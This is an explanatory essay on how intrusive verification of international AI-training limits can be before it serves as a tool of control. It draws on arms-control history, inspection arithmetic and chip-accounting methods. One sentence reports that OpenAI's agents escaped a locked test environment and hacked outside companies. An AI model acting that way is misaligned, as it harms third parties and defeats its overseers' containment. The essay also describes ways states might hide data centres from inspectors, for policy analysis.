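# How intrusive can verification of AI development be before it becomes a tool of control?

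## What is verification, and when does it become control?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule it agreed to. Since the Cold War, governments have used satellites, seismographs and visiting inspectors to check whether other governments are keeping their promises about missiles, nuclear tests and chemical weapons. No similar agreement exists yet for artificial intelligence, but some researchers and AI company employees want to prepare one that would limit or slow the training of the most capable systems and include a way to tell whether everyone is complying.

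The access that makes a check believable can also serve other ends. An inspector who confirms how much computing a company did last month may also be able to copy its best ideas, and a government that can demand inspections can schedule one for the week of a product launch. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that states believe the openness they need to prove compliance makes them less secure. The study regards this tradeoff as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

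### What an inspector would be checking

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers, called model weights. Training produces the weights. A program feeds the model text, images or practice problems, measures how far its output falls short of what the developer wants, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can skip the training. Algorithmic secrets are the methods, code and know-how a developer uses to train better models. They are in some ways harder to protect from a visitor than the weights, because a good method may fit in a page of notes and can improve every model the thief trains from then on.

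Compute is the processing power that training and inference consume. People count it in chips, in chip-hours or in arithmetic operations, and the measures convert into one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. The run then uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

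If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site needs 150 megawatts for the whole three months. That is more power than 100,000 American homes use.

People think large training runs can be checked because they need so much hardware and power. Only a few firms can make the chips, and a building that draws that much power is hard to hide. Harack and colleagues argue that it is easier to put verifiable controls on compute, because it is physical, than on data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Specialised chips also outperform other hardware by a wide margin, so anyone trying to evade checks cannot easily do without them.

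Two trends could weaken the case. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small data centres with little loss, and better algorithms may get more capability out of the same compute. Harack and colleagues assume both trends and still conclude that about five years of serious effort could make it possible to verify rules on data-centre computing, which they think nobody can do today. That estimate depends on governments and companies building and installing special verification hardware that is not yet in place.

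Data centres are large enough to spot from outside, but a satellite picture does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Harack and colleagues therefore find outside observation of limited use for verifying rules about computation. Checking those rules requires a person or a device inside the data centre.

### The vocabulary of inspection

Most of the terms come from arms control, and an invented treaty makes them easier to follow. Suppose two rival countries agree that nobody on their soil will train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, and that each will declare its large data centres to the other.

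*National technical means* are a state's own tools for watching from outside, such as satellites and seismographs. For example, one country might photograph the other every week to look for new buildings with very large power connections. A *routine inspection* is a scheduled or sampled visit to a site that its owner has declared. Inspectors might draw six data centres from the list of declared sites each year and count the chips in them. A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit, requested on suspicion, which may reach undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such visits. Under the invented treaty, one country could demand entry to an undeclared warehouse that uses 200 megawatts.

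The warehouse's owner will want to hide some things from inspectors, including some that are legal. *Managed access* means rules that let the inspected party cover or withhold sensitive things while still giving inspectors enough access to answer their question. For example, the owner might switch off the screens and drape the cabling but let inspectors count racks and read the electricity meter. A *quota* is a fixed number of inspections or flights that a party may carry out or must accept in a period, such as two challenge inspections a year in each direction. The *inspectorate* is the body that employs and sends the inspectors.

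### Who checks whom

In the invented treaty, two states check each other. Nuclear policy also has a second arrangement, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency examines civilian nuclear programmes inside states. Its core task is to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. Under arms control agreements, states judge whether other states' behaviour fits the restrictions they have all accepted. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that people who borrow nuclear analogies for AI often conflate the two arrangements. Arms control agreements also vary enormously in how intrusive their verification is. Verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US-Soviet missile agreement of 1987, was extremely intrusive, whereas the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty works entirely at a distance.

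When rival countries inspect each other, each has every reason to want the other's secrets, but each must also open its own sites on the same terms, which gives it a reason not to abuse its access. An agency that inspects companies probably has less use for their secrets, but it also has less to restrain it, because the companies never get to inspect the agency. It is more likely to begin directing the work it was meant to watch than to steal secrets.

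An AI agreement would probably need both arrangements at once. Governments would make the promises, but most of the evidence would be on the premises of private firms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that these firms developed the technology without the state incubating it.

### Four ways a check turns into control

Any limit on training is a form of control, but one the parties have agreed to. Verification becomes a tool of control, in the sense used here, when someone uses access or power granted for checking compliance to collect secrets, extract concessions or steer lawful work. A working test for any inspection rule or monitoring device consists of four questions. Does it collect more than is needed to check compliance? Can anyone use visits, delays or accusations as pressure? Does the checker move from observing work to approving or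 stopping it? Does it bind some parties but not others?

Excess collection is the most familiar of these. For example, inspectors checking whether a training run stayed under 10²⁷ operations might need only chip counts, electricity records and a sample of logs. If they also ask for the complete training code for context, developers in their country could be using the company's methods within a year. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a careful inspector can always think of a reason to want one more file. How much collection is excessive depends on how the rule is worded. A cap on operations requires fairly little information, while a ban on a certain kind of research may require inspectors to read the research.

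Inspections can exert pressure even if the inspectors learn nothing. A country could file a challenge against its rival's leading developer whenever trade talks stall. If each visit idled 100,000 chips for four days, it would cost about $29 million at $3 per chip-hour, and news of the accusation would unsettle the developer's customers. An inspectorate could get a similar effect by withholding its findings, leaving a company under suspicion until the company concedes something the treaty doesn't require.

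The move from observing to approving tends to look like an administrative convenience. Under the invented treaty, inspectors report breaches and governments decide how to respond. Suppose the inspectorate then asks developers to clear every large run in advance, to avoid investigations afterwards. Developers would now need permission for lawful work, and an official could favour one company by answering its requests sooner. Governments may have good reasons to create an approval power, and they can do so openly, with limits and a right of appeal. The worry is that a checking role could grow into an approval power without anyone having decided to grant it.

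Unequal coverage is harder to spot because the text of an agreement can look even-handed. For example, a treaty might exempt government sites. If private companies do all the advanced training in one country and a state laboratory does it in the other, inspectors would visit only the first, even though both countries signed the same terms. States sometimes accept unequal terms knowingly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. So unequal coverage is a drawback for the parties to weigh, and perhaps not always a reason to refuse an agreement.

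These four criteria don't measure how intrusive a check is. A team that spends a month inside a data centre could meet all four if it sees only what the rule requires and has no authority to halt anything, while a chip that makes visits unnecessary fails if a foreign government can disable it at will. People will also disagree about how strictly to apply the test, because those who propose giving inspectors full access to AI companies tend to fear a missed violation more than a leaked secret.

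### Why the question is live in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signers in early August at 1,324, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers did not call for a stop or a pause. They argued that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's summary in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

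The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) later examined the letter's case in detail. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but thought the claims that this poses serious risk and that pacing is the remedy rested more on qualitative argument. It also found "pacing" vague, and proposed setting thresholds for particular automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and encouraging companies that cross one to move resources elsewhere. Verifying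 such thresholds would be more intrusive than metering power, because a power meter can't show what a piece of research is about. IFP seems alert to the danger of misuse. One of its criteria for near-term policy is to avoid "establishing a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused". It recommends that Washington fund verification research, have a fully verifiable data centre built, and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

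That dialogue came out of the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to launch it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Asia Society noted that Washington at first issued no parallel statement. The two sides held a first session in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify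 who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged coordination on AI security risks and Trump opposed global rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

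The two governments have announced no limits on AI training, so inspectors would not yet have a training rule to check. The military promise is a poor place to begin, since Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited degree even after five years of work. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The American body with the most expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests companies' models under voluntary arrangements and has no regulatory power. China has no evaluator with clear authority either.

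## How many inspections make a check credible?

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI training, each would have to decide how many inspections to demand and how many to accept. More inspections catch more cheating, but they also reveal more to a rival. Sometimes no number of inspections satisfies both sides, and the agreement fails even though both would have been better off with it.

### Enough access, and safe access

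In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, when both could save money by negotiating the outcome they would otherwise reach by racing. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government that means to comply can prove it by letting inspectors in, so they try to explain why governments refuse inspections.

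Coe and Vaynman model bargaining between a state that could arm and a rival that could respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival with only spies and satellites, or it can open itself to monitoring. A deal must meet what they call the transparency and security requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state won't try it. The security requirement is that the rival must not learn so much from monitoring that attacking or racing becomes more attractive than keeping the deal.

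The transparency requirement can be written as an inequality. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let S be the value the deal creates, D the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, and k the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state complies if

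[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × D − k.

The left side is the reward a cheater would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. That chance includes cases where the cheating succeeds, because in the model everyone sees a new weapon immediately. The right side is the average gain from cheating. A larger prize requires a higher τ, which sets a minimum for the access inspectors need.

The security requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. Inspectors may learn where a base is weak or how a leader travels, and the more they learn, the more their government could gain by breaking the deal. The inspected state foresees this and keeps them out. If a credible check needs more access than the security requirement allows, no level of access is both enough and safe.

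Coe and Vaynman find that without that side effect, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the second state would see cheating immediately and respond just as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be weaker for having signed, and both would save the cost of the race. So in their account, the root problem is that the monitoring state can't promise to ignore everything else it sees, not that states can arm in secret.

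The gap between the fewest inspections that make a check credible and the most that can be done before it becomes a tool of control depends on what the agreement limits and what is located nearby. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a limited number of sites. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that could be done on many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit all of them to check a ban on that.

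### The historical evidence

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme before the war and parts of its biological programme for years afterwards, so watching from outside could not reassure the United States. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. But the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and it contributed to the war of 2003. The evidence of Iraq's motive is unusually good because captured tapes record Saddam and senior officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

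Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Countries could count each other's battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build, mostly in the open. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors to visit. Britain refused such visits because they would have revealed how low its stocks had run. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this "the bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

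During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, whereas the similar SALT I talks led to an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without a visit. The agreement limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles inside them because the satellites could see the silos. For the missile treaty of 1987, the Americans first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections but concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves, and narrower access made the treaty possible.

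Soviet political leaders changed their minds about the same treaty, which complicates the theory. They decided that their generals had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that visits would do little military harm. So the perceived danger of access depended partly on who assessed it. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for their own country, confident that the Soviets would say no. The trade-off clearly mattered in all these negotiations, but it is harder to show that it decided each one.

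AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no checks at all and calls this a political choice. Some of the governments that signed them may have thought outside observation was enough, while others may have preferred an agreement without inspections to one with them.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests came to depend on how many on-site inspections would be allowed each year. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. In August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

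Nikita Khrushchev revived the Soviet offer of two or three inspections in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. John F. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned eight to ten, already fewer than the 12 to 20 the United States had previously sought. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official account of the talks, notes that Dean's conversations were informal and took place without an interpreter. Khrushchev kept to two or three, while the United States had lowered its request to seven by February 1963.

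In April the two Western ambassadors in Moscow proposed another formula, which the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described as a total of about 30 inspections spread over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left underground testing legal.

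*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that the figures of three and seven inspections were each a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical expert's finding. The record mostly supports this. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, and Khrushchev wrote that he considered inspections unnecessary and was offering a few only to get an agreement. He had often maintained that more than three would amount to spying, but it seems unlikely that a fourth would have posed a danger the first three did not.

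Scientific progress did lower the number of inspections the United States demanded. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* linked the drop to advances in detection, and better instruments do leave fewer disputed tremors. But Kennedy could not learn from an instrument how much risk of exposure Khrushchev would accept. Even a compromise at five inspections might not have produced a treaty. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, ten private meetings in January 1963 covered inspection procedures and the placement of automatic seismic stations as well as the number of inspections, and they ended with substantive differences.

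### The arithmetic of deterrence

Simple arithmetic shows how a number of visits relates to a level of doubt. Suppose a violation could be at any one of N sites, inspectors visit q of them at random each year, and a visit to the guilty site reveals the violation with probability s, the sensitivity of the inspection. The yearly chance of catching it is

P = s × q / N.

Now let G be what a government gains if it cheats and gets away with it, and L what it loses if inspectors catch it. Cheating then brings (1 − P) × G − P × L on average. This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

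P > G / (G + L).

An AI agreement might cover 200 large data centres and allow 20 inspections a year, the cap in one draft AI treaty. If the sites are chosen at random and each visit has a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance of catching a single violator is 0.8 × 20/200, or 8%. If a violator loses four times as much by getting caught as it gains by cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 1/5, or 20%, to deter it. That would take 51 visits a year.

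If satellite pictures, power records and a tip from an employee instead narrow the list to 25 sites, the same 20 visits give 0.8 × 20/25, or 64%. Even seven visits would give 22%, which is enough. Giving inspectors so much access that they never miss anything at the sites they visit would raise the original 8% only to 10%. Good targeting can replace many visits, and it can do more than deeper access at each site. The same arithmetic applies to sampling computations inside a data centre.

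The short list helps only if it includes the guilty site, but it need not be very reliable. With 20 visits, the chance of detection stays above 20% as long as the list includes that site about one time in three. A careful inspectorate would still visit some sites outside the list, since a cheat who guessed what was on it would move elsewhere.

Kennedy's objection to confining inspections to earthquake zones was about targeting. A tremor is more suspicious where earthquakes are rare, so an inspection there is more useful. But targeting inspections is politically harder than choosing them at random, because a targeted inspection implies an accusation.

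In the test-ban dispute, choosing between three and seven inspections a year meant guessing how badly Moscow would mind exposure. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year (an invented figure), one of them a secret test, and inspectors always recognized a test if they visited its site. Three visits would give a 4% chance of detection, which would deter only a government that stood to lose more than 22 times what it hoped to gain. Seven visits would raise the chance to 10%, enough to deter a government that stood to lose more than nine times what it hoped to gain.

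The formula leaves out false alarms. If one in 20 inspections of an innocent site wrongly suggests a violation, 20 visits a year produce about one false accusation a year. If a real violation occurs only one year in ten and inspectors have an 8% chance of finding it, a century of inspections would produce roughly 100 false alarms and perhaps one true finding. Further visits could clear up most of the false alarms, but each would give inspectors more access to a party that had done nothing wrong.

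Hidden sites are a more serious omission. Visits to listed buildings can't find a violation in an unlisted one, however many visits the treaty allows. One discovery can prove a violation, but no number of clean visits can rule out a hidden site. Harack and colleagues count this asymmetric burden of proof among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. For finding hidden sites, intelligence and the right to visit undeclared places matter more than a large quota of visits.

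The loss L is also easy to overstate, because a cheat who is caught may not be punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American research group, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because doing so would endanger the agreement. If a cheat expects to lose only half of what it stands to gain, the threshold rises from 20% to 67%, and even the targeted inspections, at 64%, no longer deter. More inspections are therefore a poor substitute for a credible response, even if NIPP is too pessimistic about arms control in general.

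### Timing and surprise

The calculation so far treats a year as one event. But inspectors arrive on particular days, and the inspected party can count how many visits remain. Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, in which one player chooses when to check and the other chooses when to cheat. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an inspector with a fixed number of checks to use on a series of events, such as seismic events under a test ban.

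The smallest version has two months and one visit. Assume that a visit always catches any cheating in the month it takes place, and that getting caught loses a cheat as much as undetected cheating gains. If the inspectors' choice of month is predictable, the other side cheats in the other month. A formula in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) implies that the inspectors should come in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. Someone who cheats in the first month then gets away with it two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average of a third of the gain from undetected cheating. Someone who waits can cheat freely if the visit has already been used, which happens one time in three, and otherwise behaves. That also averages a third, so neither timing is better for the cheat.

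The average gain in longer games, still with equal stakes and a single intended violation, is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where n is the number of periods, m is the number of visits and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. With three visits in 12 months, a cheat can expect 55% of the prize. With seven it can expect 10%. The simpler arithmetic would have declared seven visits sufficient, since they cover 58% of the months and the threshold with equal stakes is 50%. It misses the cheat's option of waiting to see whether the visits run out early.

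A fixed annual quota can therefore leave a period at the end of every year when the inspected party can cheat without risking an inspection. The 30 inspections over seven years proposed in 1963 could have run out only once, although the gap afterwards might have been long. Von Stengel also shows that inspectors do better if they can commit in advance to a random schedule. The inspected party then complies as long as any inspections remain, which is a good reason to keep one in reserve. None of this works if the inspected party gets enough warning to remove the evidence.

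Speed matters as well as surprise. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter cheating and, failing that, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. A secret weapons plant may stand for years, and an 8% yearly chance of discovery adds up to 34% over five. A training run may last only 90 days, so about five of the 20 annual visits fall within it. If the run leaves no trace afterwards, only those visits can catch it, and the chance of discovery drops to 2%. Records that outlast the run would let later visits detect it, but if the developer has already copied the model, discovery comes too late to contain it.

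Inspection games can also account for false alarms. In *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, the method scientists use to decide whether a result could be due to chance. They extend it to cover a cheat that, unlike a natural process, can choose its behaviour with the inspector's method in mind. An inspector who requires less evidence before raising an alarm catches more cheats but also accuses more innocent parties.

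### Does better monitoring make exposure worse?

In August 2026 Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued that AI makes the older trade-off harder to manage. He imagines a US-Chinese agreement that requires each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Software that is good at detecting undeclared runs would also be good at inferring other things from the same data. Repeated simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and next year's software might extract more from the stored reports.

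Daley then describes a loop in which fear of such inferences leads a government to restrict its data, making its rival less sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting it requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. He concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

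In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers the floor, because inspectors need less raw access to catch a cheat. It also lowers the ceiling, because each piece of data reveals more. The room for agreement shrinks only if the ceiling falls faster than the floor. Daley gives good reasons to expect both to fall but measures neither, so his argument shows that the room could shrink without establishing that it generally will.

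The Cold War record is mixed. Satellites made SALT I possible by improving detection without letting inspectors in. The United States demanded fewer test-ban inspections as seismology improved, the opposite of what the loop predicts. But the Soviet Union didn't offer more in return, and it ended up offering none. Daley's account of domestic opponents also has a precedent. A country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, and critics of a test ban treated that possibility as disqualifying even though it was uncertain how well this would work in practice.

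His warning seems strongest for data that the inspected side hands over continuously, and weakest for better analysis of what is already visible from outside. If new software for analysing satellite images cuts a list of 200 suspect data centres to 25, inspectors can make fewer visits and see fewer secrets. A rival would probably run that software on those images with or without a treaty, so it makes little sense to blame verification for what the rival learns that way.

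Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that anything similar would work against a hostile state. He also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join, even if the monitoring leaked nothing.

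## What would a verifier of AI training have to see?

Calculations about inspections are based on the assumption that inspectors who visit the site of a violation will probably detect it. At a data centre, whether they would depends on what the agreement forbids. An inspector can count chips while seeing little of value to a rival, but may need to read the developer's code to determine what those chips computed last month.

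*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) breaks the task into claims that together amount to compliance: the uses a developer declares are genuine and allowed, declared data centres have no undeclared uses, and no large data centre is missing from the list. A cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

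The table lists five claims that an AI agreement might require someone to check. Most of the time estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks powerful AI would most likely kill everyone if companies built it under current conditions.

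| Claim | Least evidence that could settle it | What the evidence exposes | When it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are where their owner says | A register of chips, visits to count a sample, cameras | Chip numbers and locations, including military ones | Now |
| No large undeclared site exists | Satellite images, chip sales records, power data, informants | Little from outside; chip buyers and grid data if the state hands over records | Now for sites above about 10 megawatts, unreliably below |
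| A site runs only inference | Connections too slow for large training, with visits and cameras to confirm them | Network layout; customer data if inspectors also need logs | Within a year |
| Training runs stay under a limit | Confirmed records of enough chip time to leave no room for a larger run | Research schedules; code, data and weights if inspectors read them directly | Now with access to code, otherwise after one to five years of development |
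| Nobody does a forbidden kind of research | Code, experiment records, interviews with researchers | Algorithmic secrets, research plans, possibly military work | No dependable method yet |

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of them hold AI chips, and a developer may be able to spread one training run over several. In their low-tech scheme, each country lists its AI data centres and the chips inside, inspectors check a random sample, and cameras record whether any chips leave between visits. They thought governments could start almost immediately. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 plants make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and provides no information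 about what happens between visits.

Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that an inspector on such a visit would pick up an important secret with human senses alone. A person walking through a data centre sees the layout of the building, the hardware and how it is connected, which is mostly what the visit is for.

That seems right about weights, which nobody can memorise, but the count may be sensitive. Baker and colleagues grant that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, though they note the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A count also shows how much computing a country really has. A government that had exaggerated its strength would have the same motive for refusing inspectors as Britain did between the world wars.

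Armed forces are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other military equipment, so that inspectors visiting one don't see the other. For the most secretive users, they suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check and monitor even after the owner had moved them to an undisclosed location.

### Looking for hidden data centres

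Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as limits get tighter. Sales records can show which companies own most advanced AI chips. Of about 20.2 million chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the total.

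Analysts can find data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of comparison) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the sort of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

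Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre's demand is high and steady day and night, but so is that of a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also list ways an owner could deliberately hide a data centre, including putting it inside a power plant, pumping its heat into a large body of water and buying chips through shell companies. They suggest paying insiders for information, as the US securities regulator does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. This would help most with large sites, since a small one has few employees who could talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if its owner works to conceal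 it.

How much this matters depends on the limit. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden chips would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, a month to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴. Published proposals include all three limits. Satellites and sales records could do much to enforce the highest limit but would be nearly useless for the lowest. A draft treaty that Scher co-wrote in 2025 sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations and would require monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. A group that small could be in almost any office building, so inspectors would need a right to enter any building they suspected.

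### Telling inference from training

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they may need to check a developer's claim that a site only serves customers. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, and most AI chips can do either. But large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, whereas a few dozen chips can serve a model on their own. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, but would not need to see any code. This could probably be done within a year using existing technology.

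Slowing connections enough to prevent training may be the best option for governments in a hurry, but it may also rule out permitted uses that move more data, such as generating video. So a check that exposes very little can still constrain lawful work. The check is also becoming less conclusive, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing what succeeds, and those attempts are inference. A site could honestly pass as inference-only while producing material for training elsewhere.

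Power draw and other outward signs are easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a developer might make training look like inference by running it about 20% less efficiently, a loss a government could easily accept. The signs become more reliable if an inspector reads the code once, records the pattern of power and network use that goes with permitted work, and later checks that the pattern has not changed. Reading the code once is less intrusive than having permanent access to it, but may still reveal a valuable method.

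Chips that could only do inference would avoid much of this. Companies already sell chips that specialise in inference, but MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 update of the same work, warns that a determined government might still manage to train on them. The chips would have to be designed to prevent training.

### Accounting for chip time

A limit on the size of training runs is harder to check, because some training is allowed. Inspectors would have to show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. A country with 20 sites of 100,000 chips each has about 4.3 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 700 million of them, or 16%. If inspectors can confirm that more than 84% of the chip time went to other work, no such run could have taken place within those 90 days. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, they would have to confirm this for 99.8% of the chip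 time.

A lower limit therefore means opening far more records, most of them about lawful business. The records may also not be precise enough to enforce it. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer could declare 10²⁵ operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. That gap hardly matters under a high limit, but it could hide a violation under a low one.

Confirming what a chip did is the sensitive part of verification. Inspectors could read the code and logs, which requires no new technology. Alternatively, a machine that both sides trust could repeat the computation, an option Scher and Thiergart thought was one to five years away. They conclude that, in general, giving inspectors more access can substitute for developing new technology.

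This helps to explain why two reports with similar views of the technology differ so much about timing. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even at very short notice, if they had the political will to open their sites. Harack and colleagues, who include Scher, say that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today. They assume that states will use AI for secret work and will not expose it. So a government that wants an agreement this year would have to accept much more intrusive checks than one that can wait for better verification equipment. That equipment may take longer than the original estimates suggest. More than a year after the first report, MIRI still found that the security of current chips was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from faking their location.

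### Halts, limits and bans

How much a verifier must see depends largely on how the rule is worded. A halt to all large training is the easiest to check. In the extreme case, owners switch off their chips, and inspectors can confirm this with a power meter, without reading any code. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a temporary pause first among its options because it is relatively simple to enforce, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. If a rule allows some training, inspectors need enough detail to distinguish it from prohibited training.

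Ease of verification is a reason to favour a rule, but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a government may reasonably choose to show inspectors more, rather than accept a halt, so that its companies can keep working.

Bans on kinds of research are the hardest to check. If an agreement forbids experiments on automating AI research, for example, some of those experiments need only a few chips, and a researcher can work out an idea with none. Baker and colleagues limit most of their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because checking anything smaller could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Below that size, inspectors would have to read code and question researchers about the algorithmic secrets their employers most want to keep.

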